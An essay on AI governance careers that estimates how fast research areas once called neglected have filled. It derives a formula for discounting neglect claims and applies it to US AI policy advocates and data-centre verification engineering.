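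Companies now make these decisions with much more at stake. In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the public release of Mythos, which it said had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and worked with a few partners to fix them first. According to 80,000 Hours, a public version followed eight weeks later, days before the forced withdrawal in June. Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted access to their cryptography research, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

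Access also comes up earlier than it used to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A policy that covers only public release would not apply to a model that thousands of employees already use.

There is still no common policy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access standards as fragmented, with developers setting them case by case and governments trying to regain some control. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)*, by Anderljung and von Knebel, still listed why some companies release their model weights as one of 78 open questions. Rules for American companies alone would leave a large gap, because most known frontier models from China are free for anyone to download, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

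It is unclear whether access policy is still neglected. Many people make decisions about access, and the American government has had a voluntary framework for early access since June 2026. But most of these people are executives and officials with other responsibilities, and it is hard to name three organisations with staff who work mainly on access policy.

### Technical standards

*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* gave two reasons to write technical standards for AI. Legislators can refer to a standard in a law, which makes a good safety method mandatory for every developer. Competing companies can also use standards to agree on limits without breaking competition law.

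Legislators began passing AI laws before the organisations needed to write technical standards existed. *Position* (2024), which argues that governance needs more technical research and talent, cites a count of AI laws in 128 countries that rose from 1 in 2016 to 28 by 2023. Technical standards pass the test because those organisations now exist. The American centre at NIST has standards in its name and its mandate, Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of proposed international standards, and the security task force has its first draft.

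Finished standards remain scarce, and Chaver found few that legislators could adopt. An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), points out that nuclear facilities have official hazard categories, each with required safeguards, while AI developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous. It would give government agencies six months to publish a similar scale for AI.

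Adding experts doesn't always produce a standard sooner. A commenter on the 2022 post cited an account of nuclear test ban negotiations in which engineers designing the monitoring system sought more certainty than the governments needed. According to that account, this delayed the talks and let opponents portray the treaty as unreliable.

### Impact statements at a research conference

One item on the 2021 list stayed small because the practice it concerned almost disappeared. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work. The organisers hoped that researchers would think about possible harms before publishing. Shevlane suggested interviewing the organisers to find out whether the rule had worked and what had shaped it.

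By the time Shevlane wrote the proposal, the organisers were already replacing the rule. For 2021, authors had to fill in a checklist on whether their paper discussed negative impacts, and they could answer no. Because the original requirement lasted for only one conference, nobody could follow its effects over several years, but Shevlane could still ask whether criticism from researchers had weakened it.

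The subject then became even less important as the main decisions about risk moved elsewhere. Since 2023, developers have made many of these decisions under their own safety frameworks, when they train and release a model. Even an excellent impact statement at NeurIPS would not have affected when Anthropic released Mythos, because a conference can set rules only for the papers it receives, and companies keep some of their most important work private.

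Someone who specialised in impact statements in 2021 would probably have found few competitors in 2026, but also little demand for the work. In the k/R rule for marginal value, R stayed small while k fell. An area can therefore still have few people working in it and become a worse choice each year.

### The share that filled

| Area (year listed) | When listed | In 2025 or 2026 | Filled? |
|---|---|---|---|
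| China's access to advanced chips (2021) | CSET had studied it in detail | Export controls, with staff at BIS, CSET and RAND | Yes |
| Public computing power for researchers (2021) | The US, Britain and the EU were considering it | All three run public programmes | Yes |
| Chip and cloud companies as checkpoints (2021) | Proposals for monitoring customers | US rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, but Chaver counts only 2–10 people on controlling misuse, including customer checks | Doubtful |
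| Hardware for enforcing rules (2022) | Speculative designs | Several teams with grants, but no law in force and little regular funding | Doubtful |
| Software for enforcing rules (2022) | Early methods for auditing models | Many model testers, but Chaver counts only 20–30 people on verifying how data centres use their chips | Doubtful |
| Finding hidden data centres by heat or electromagnetic signals (2022) | An idea | No known organisation with dedicated staff | No |
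| Information security (2022, 2023) | "Very neglected" | RAND, the security task force, company teams and a European legal duty | Yes |
| Forecasting AI (2022) | Few papers and little data on computing trends, according to *Transformative AI and Compute* | Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute, with philanthropic funding | Yes |
| Technical standards (2022) | A proposed way to spread safety methods | NIST, Britain's AISI and the security task force, but few finished standards | Yes |
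| Grantmaking for technical work (2022) | Several AI funders already existed | More funders and money, but too few grantmakers | Doubtful |
| Technical advice to policymakers (2022) | Mostly part-time work | Think tanks and institutes give advice, but few people do only this | Doubtful |
| Frontier model evaluations (2023) | A few specialist testers | METR, Apollo, AISI and official testing programmes | Yes |
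| Publication and access to models (2021, 2023) | Companies decided case by case | They still do, alongside a voluntary US framework | Doubtful |
| Communication about risk (2023) | Short of skilled communicators | Pause AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, with philanthropic funding | Yes |
| AI and inequality (2021) | Economists already studied automation | Britain funds research on jobs, but less of the work concerns very advanced AI | Doubtful |
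| Mind-reading technology (2021) | No impressive devices | Some US states protect brain data, but no known group of organisations studies the wider political effects | No |
| 12 single studies (2021) | Projects lasting from months to several years | Probably none has three organisations of its own | Not in the main count |

Two of the 12 studies are about how companies govern themselves. The other ten cover nuclear strategists, nanotechnology, technology bubbles, common ideas about AI, trade theory, impact statements, military accidents, Chinese nuclear safety, the influence of chip and cloud companies, and whether other governments copy California's AI rules. The California question has become more important as Congress argues over whether to override state laws, but no field has formed around it.

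Seven of the 16 areas clearly filled up, two did not, and seven are doubtful. The share that filled up is therefore between 44 and 88 percent, or about two-thirds if half of the doubtful cases are counted as filled.

| Items counted | Number | Clearly filled | If every doubtful case filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 16 | 7 (44%) | 14 (88%) |
| Areas outside compute governance and evaluations | 9 | 4 (44%) | 8 (89%) |
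| All areas and single studies | 28 | 7 (25%) | 14 (50%) |

The nine areas outside compute governance and evaluations filled at about the same rate as the whole group. This suggests the best-known areas were not rare exceptions, although changing one of the nine from "no" to "yes" would shift the share by 11 percentage points. The range for all 28 items is lower only because single studies rarely attract several organisations, so it is weak evidence about areas a person could build a career in.

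The outcomes were also not independent. Public interest in AI after ChatGPT helped evaluations, communication and technical standards at about the same time, and the same few philanthropists funded many of the groups involved. The 16 areas therefore provide less evidence than 16 unrelated cases would. Without a product like ChatGPT, far fewer of them might have filled up.

The people who wrote the lists also chose topics they found promising, and some helped to fill them. Anderljung, for example, wrote the 2021 section on compute and later worked on compute governance. If a list were written by people with less influence, or covered less promising subjects, a smaller share of its areas would probably fill up. Some of the areas also already had people working on them. Anderljung described China's access to chips as by far the most closely studied part of compute governance, so its later growth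 is weak evidence about what happens to areas with almost nobody in them.

The lists also left out areas that later grew. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* later added model evaluations, forecasts of hardware trends, cooperative AI (designing systems that avoid costly conflicts with one another) and AI control (limiting what an untrustworthy AI system can do). The count uses only the original eight kinds of work, because including areas added later would bring back the selection problem. But anyone relying on the original post in September 2022 would have found little about model evaluations, an area that filled up within about a year.

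The ideas of 2021 also had longer to attract people than those in the 2023 guide, more than five years compared with less than four. An area may also still be empty because nobody needs the work yet. For example, equipment that finds hidden data centres by their heat would be most useful to governments that had agreed to limit AI development and suspected each other of cheating, but no such agreement is in force.

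## How far to discount a claim of neglect made today

Someone who reads that an area has 15 people in it needs to know how many it will have during the years they work there. Nobody can know that in advance, but the record since 2020 gives a rough way to estimate it.

### Checking the claim

The discount depends first on the claim's age. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts "a few dozen" people trying to stop AI from putting extreme power in very few hands. The article describes grantmaking as of September 2025, so the count is probably about 15 months old. If "a few dozen" meant 36, and the area has since grown by 30 to 70 percent a year, 50 to 70 people now work in it. McAleese's counts allow roughly that range of growth rates for AI governance as a whole between 2022 and 2025, depending on how one corrects for missing organisations.

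The next step is to find the headcount on which the claim is based. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but puts the figure for many other risks "in the tens". That could mean 15 people or 90, and under the k/R rule one more person adds six times as much to a field of 15 as to a field of 90. A reader who finds no number has to estimate one, even if only by asking a few people in the area to list their colleagues.

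The count will leave some people out. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many officials, lawyers, academics and campaigners work against milder forms of power concentration. Some of what they do also helps against the extreme form, so a fairer size for the area is:

effective size = people counted + s × people left out

Here s is the share of the others' work that could replace the work of the people counted. If 36 people are counted, 2,000 others work on the milder problem, and s is 5 percent, the area has the equivalent of 136 people. Nobody has measured s, but a guess is better than ignoring the others' work, which treats s as zero.

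The next step is to look for the kind of event that came before earlier inflows. Compute governance, evaluations and the safety institutes filled mostly because a powerful organisation wanted the work done and could pay for it, so a new budget or legal duty is a much better sign of an inflow than an open letter. An area such as power concentration could stay small for years. 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant programme for it, worth $4 million, and advised most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because clumsy efforts could backfire and partly because there were few jobs.

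The last step, choosing a growth rate, is the least certain. A small area can grow much faster than the field around it. An area that goes from 10 people to 100 in three years grows 115 percent a year, and evaluations probably grew at least that fast after 2022.

### The discount formula

Let R₀ be the number of people in the area today, and let the area grow at a continuous rate g, so that after t years it has R₀e^(gt) people. Under the k/R rule, one more person then adds value at a rate of k ÷ (R₀e^(gt)) a year. Adding this up over T years gives that person's total contribution:

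contribution = (k ÷ R₀) × (1 − e^(−gT)) ÷ g

A reader who assumes that the area will stay the same size expects (k ÷ R₀) × T. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the expected value that survives:

share kept = (1 − e^(−gT)) ÷ (gT)

The continuous rate g is the natural logarithm of one plus the annual growth rate, so 30 percent a year gives 0.262 and 70 percent gives 0.531. Over five years, a person keeps about 56 percent of the expected value at 30 percent growth and 35 percent at 70 percent. Most of the loss comes in the later years, because at 70 percent growth the value of an extra year's work falls to 59 percent of its starting level after one year, 35 percent after two and 7 percent after five.

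Training makes the loss larger. If an area of 10 people grows 70 percent a year, someone who trains for two years first will join about 29 people instead of 10. A delay of D years multiplies the share by e^(−gD). Two years of training followed by five years of work leaves 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12 percent of what the original count implied.

But the area may not fill. If it fills with probability p and otherwise keeps its present size, the expected share is:

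expected share = p × (share kept if it fills) + (1 − p)

Between 44 and 88 percent of the 16 areas on the old lists filled, depending on how many doubtful cases are counted, or about two-thirds if half of them are. If an area called neglected today has a two-thirds chance of filling, and areas that fill grow 70 percent a year, a person who starts now and stays five years can expect to keep, on average, 57 percent of the benefit of working in a neglected area. That figure is 71 percent if the chance of filling is 44 percent, and 43 percent if the chance is 88 percent.

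| Plan | 30% growth | 70% growth | 70% growth, two-thirds chance of filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, work five years | 56% | 35% | 57% |
| Train for two years, work five years | 33% | 12% | 41% |
| One-year grant, spent now | 88% | 78% | 85% |
| New institution, one year to set up and ten to run | 27% | 11% | 41% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because they treat an area that stays empty as a good one to join. Some areas stay empty because nobody wants the work, as happened with impact statements at NeurIPS. If work in an area that stays empty is worth half as much as expected, the 57 percent falls to 40 percent.

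Two other changes raise the share. Growth of 70 percent a year can't last long, and if it stops after two years, a person who starts now keeps 45 percent over five years instead of 35. The need for the work may also grow. If k rises at a continuous rate h, g − h replaces g in the formula. With staff growing 70 percent a year and need growing 40 percent, the share over five years is 64 percent. If need grows as fast as staff, there is no discount. In evaluations, growth in need may have come fairly close to growth in staff, since every new frontier model needs tests.

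### Objections to the k/R rule

Early entrants can influence an area long after it fills. They choose the problems, write the proposals that officials later pick up, and teach the people who come next. GovAI, which dates from 2018, reports that in 2025 its researchers received more and more requests for expert input from governments and from AI companies writing safety policies. Under the k/R rule, the growth of the field should have made each of those researchers less valuable, but being established may have made them more valuable.

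Training is the easiest of these effects to quantify. If a person joins an area of 10 people that grows 70 percent a year, they might bring in one recruit at the end of each of the first four years who would never have joined otherwise. By the end of year five, the person and the recruits together have produced 72 percent of the value that a static count implied for the person alone, compared with 35 percent without the recruits. If three in four of the recruits would have joined anyway, the figure is 44 percent. GovAI now turns away thousands of applicants, so a teacher probably gets less credit in a popular area than in an obscure one.

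Early work also goes out of date. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, points out that the inspection procedures of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Someone who sets the agenda in an area like this may have to set it again two years later, when others will be competing to do so.

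A more basic objection is that small fields may have increasing returns. Cotton-Barratt himself warned that the logarithmic rule is least reliable at the beginning of a field. A team that needs a chip engineer, a cryptographer and a network specialist may produce nothing useful until it has all three. An S-shaped curve represents this better:

V = k × R² ÷ (R² + 50²)

On this curve, one more person adds about 1.8 times as much to a field of 29 as to a field of 10, so someone who trained for two years would arrive at a better time than someone who joined at once. The gain doesn't last, because in a field of 100 the next person adds only 43 percent as much as in the field of 10. The number 50 is arbitrary, and no data show where the bend lies in any part of AI governance. But the objection is a good reason not to apply the discount mechanically to an area with fewer than about 20 people. It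 is also a reason for a newcomer to join or form a team instead of working alone.

Newcomers may also have different aims. If an area grows from 10 people to 100 but only a quarter of the newcomers' work could replace that of the original 10, its effective size is 32.5 people. The next person to do the original work then adds 31 percent as much as they would have at the start, rather than the 10 percent implied by a headcount of 100. This argument is strongest where newcomers come for commercial reasons. A security firm may check where a company's data is stored but never ask whether anyone is training a dangerous model. The argument is weaker where newcomers run the same tests as the people already there.

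Areas that have filled up can also empty again. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, failed to get money from most of AI safety's institutional donors. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, thought it very likely that all ten of its staff would soon need jobs in other fields. Rules can also force people out. AMC Insights notes that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons loses experienced staff because it limits its inspectors to seven years.

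The formula also applies when an area is shrinking. If an area shrinks by 20 percent a year, g is negative, and a person who stays for five years contributes 1.8 times what a static count implies. That holds only if the work is still worth doing and somebody still funds it. Donors and officials often leave because they no longer want the work, and the person who stays may then have no one to give it to.

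### Fewer than 60 American advocates

Green-Lowe also made one of the more careful counts behind a recent claim of neglect. In 2025 he estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers on AI governance but only 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He thought the ratio should be reversed, because research changes policy only if somebody takes it to policymakers. In April of that year, the director of a congressional district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

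He searched organisations' websites and LinkedIn and sorted people by job title. He counted a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate, and divided managers' time between the two categories. He left out his own ten staff, government employees, most professors, people who worked on recruitment or conferences, and anyone whose public biography did not mention AI governance. He did not publish his list, to avoid an argument about who was on it, but offered to consider sharing it with people with a legitimate reason to see it.

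Researchers also do some advocacy. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that each spends a tenth of their time on it and is half as effective as a professional advocate. That adds the equivalent of 10 advocates and still leaves nearly three researchers per advocate. He had a stake in the answer, since donors had just declined to fund his advocacy group, but he was open enough about his method that readers can see where it might be wrong.

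The count is now about 18 months old. At 30 to 70 percent growth a year, 55.75 advocates would have become 83 to 124, so one more advocate in December 2026 would add 45 to 67 percent as much as the 2025 figure implied. No later count exists to test this estimate, but several events in 2026 suggest the number has risen.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). None of them is a professional advocate, and most probably did little beyond signing. Still, if each gave two days a year to the cause, together they would contribute as much time as about 10 full-time advocates, with better access to company executives than any campaign group has.

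More people also want to work on policy. The Federation of American Scientists received over 3,700 applications for the fellowship programme that includes its AI safety fellows, according to its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The fellows develop detailed policy proposals and try to get them adopted, so they would fall into both of Green-Lowe's categories.

Political money for AI policy has grown faster than the number of advocates plausibly could have. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict state AI laws, had launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives. If an advocate costs $250,000 a year, Anthropic's gift would pay for 80 advocates for a year, more than Green-Lowe found in the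 whole country.

However, election groups spend much of their money on advertising, which doesn't replace someone who can explain to a congressional aide how a model is trained. Their spending may even make that person more useful, because politicians who have just fought a campaign over AI have a reason to learn about it. Opponents' money has a less certain effect, because it increases the need for advocates but lowers the chance that any one of them succeeds.

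Green-Lowe's claim was therefore probably right when he made it, and it is still partly right. About 100 advocates is a better assumption today than 56, and the claim needs a larger discount for campaign advertising than for direct work with officials.

### Fifteen verification engineers

A newer claim concerns AI verification, which means checking what a data centre's chips are doing without having to trust its owner. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), Milton estimated that only about 15 engineers worldwide worked on verification full time. He counted fewer than a dozen projects, of which fewer than three had more than five full-time staff. He also estimated that total spending on technical research aimed at international agreements had been less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million. Milton runs Amodo, an engineering firm that received one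 of the 2024 grants for secure chip hardware, and he says openly that he is promoting his own business.

Verification would matter most if governments agreed to slow AI development. David (in Somerville) explains in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the verification tools are not ready, so a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working tools, the data centres could run again for permitted purposes.

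In the basic design, the owner declares what the chips are doing, the inspector's devices record traffic on the network cables, and a secure set of computers repeats samples of the work to check whether the results match. If an owner hides 300 pieces of forbidden training among ordinary work and the inspector repeats a random 1 percent of everything, the chance of catching at least one is 95 percent. Amodo is building a pilot of such a system on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The engineering is difficult because the devices must not leak the owner's secrets or give the inspector's country a way to attack the data centre.

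Milton counted only engineers, which leaves out people who work on treaties, institutions and overall designs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) alone had 27 authors. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop attended by about 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits. Chaver separately estimated that 20 to 30 people were working on how to verify data centres' use of their chips. A reasonable estimate of the field's size is 15 to 25 people for someone who wants to design hardware, and at least 40, probably more, for a policy researcher.

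The number may already be out of date. On 4 November, less than three months after Milton's article, the start-up Lucid Computing closed a $13 million funding round, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). That sum (about £9.6 million) is nearly two-thirds of the most that Milton thought anyone had ever spent in the area. Lucid has 15 people, the same as the number of engineers Milton counted worldwide.

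Lucid's staff can't all be added to Milton's count, because Milton knew of the company and presumably included some of them. Lucid's customers have promised to keep data in a particular region, and it sells them proof of where an AI model runs, which is a narrower job than checking compliance with a treaty. But Lucid also has a research arm, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes its test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results even when a method fails. So the new money may pay for some of the missing work, though investors will want the product first.

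The signs of a larger inflow are mixed. *Pacing the Frontier* called for this kind of tool, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had discussed building it with the White House. Two weeks later, TIME published Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026), about the "small group of engineers" doing the work. Milton wants Britain's AI Security Institute to review existing projects, make early grants and then start its own verification team. Any of these organisations could pay for many more engineers than the area has now.

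On the other hand, researchers from OpenAI, Google and several universities called for this work in 2020, and six years later it still had about 15 engineers. Even if it had only one in 2020, the number would have grown 57 percent a year, so an area can grow that fast for six years and still be tiny. The decisive customers would be two governments that wanted an agreement to limit AI but didn't trust each other, and no such agreement is in force.

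It seems fair to give verification a two-thirds chance of filling, with 70 percent growth if it does. The 2020 call is evidence for a lower chance, and events since July are evidence for a higher one. But the k/R rule may not hold here. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls for chip designers, data centre network engineers, cryptographers, security specialists, diplomats and people who know the Chinese AI industry. With 15 engineers divided among nearly a dozen projects, many teams must lack several of these skills, so the next few people could add more than the last few did.

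### A career, a one-year grant and a new institution

How far to discount a claim of neglect depends on what the reader plans to do. The table below applies the formula to the corrected counts. For advocacy, it uses 100 people today instead of 55.75 and assumes steady growth of 30 percent a year. For verification, it uses 25 people instead of 15 and assumes a two-thirds chance of 70 percent growth. It does not account for increasing returns or for a change in how much the work is needed.

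| Decision | Advocacy: share of original claim left | Verification: share of original claim left |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of training, then a five-year career | 18% | 25% |
| One-year grant, spent now | 49% | 51% |
| New institution, one year to set up and ten to run | 15% | 24% |

A person choosing a career loses the most, and much of the loss comes from the two years of training. An experienced lobbyist who could start tomorrow keeps 31 percent, and an engineer who already builds data centre networks keeps 34 percent. Someone who does need training should prefer skills that would still be useful if the area filled or never took off. Hardware security is one, because companies also need it to protect model weights.

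Even a loss of this size doesn't always change the decision. On 80,000 Hours' scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, keeping 25 percent of the expected value lowers a problem's score by 1.2 points, and keeping 18 percent lowers it by 1.5. A problem four points ahead of its nearest rival would still lead, but a one-point lead would disappear.

Future growth hardly matters for a funder making a one-year grant. Nearly all of the loss in the table comes from the corrected count, so a week of phone calls to find out who works in the area now would help the funder more than any forecast. The funder can also stop after a year if others arrive, which is harder for a person who has retrained.

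A shortage of people is more likely to limit a one-year grant than a shortage of ideas. Milton thinks £10 million would put Britain at the front of the area. At £200,000 per engineer, that would pay for 50 engineers for a year, more than three times as many as he could find worldwide. Much of the money would have to go towards attracting engineers from other industries, and few will leave a secure job for a 12-month post. The grant would also have to compete with salaries in AI. According to AMC Insights, international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

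An institution looks like the worst choice in the table for advocacy and no better than a career for verification, because it will do most of its work after the area has filled. But the k/R rule is least reliable for institutions. A new institution can cause part of the inflow by training and employing people, and its founders can change its subject when the original gap closes. METR, for instance, has moved from testing single models towards assessing whole companies.

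Some institutions also become more useful as others enter the area. If 20 teams were building verification devices, all of them would need a place where experts could attack their devices, and a shared test site would do far more good than it does with a handful of users. A twentieth team building a similar device would add much less. A funder who expects an area to fill should therefore work out what it would still lack once crowded, and set that up.
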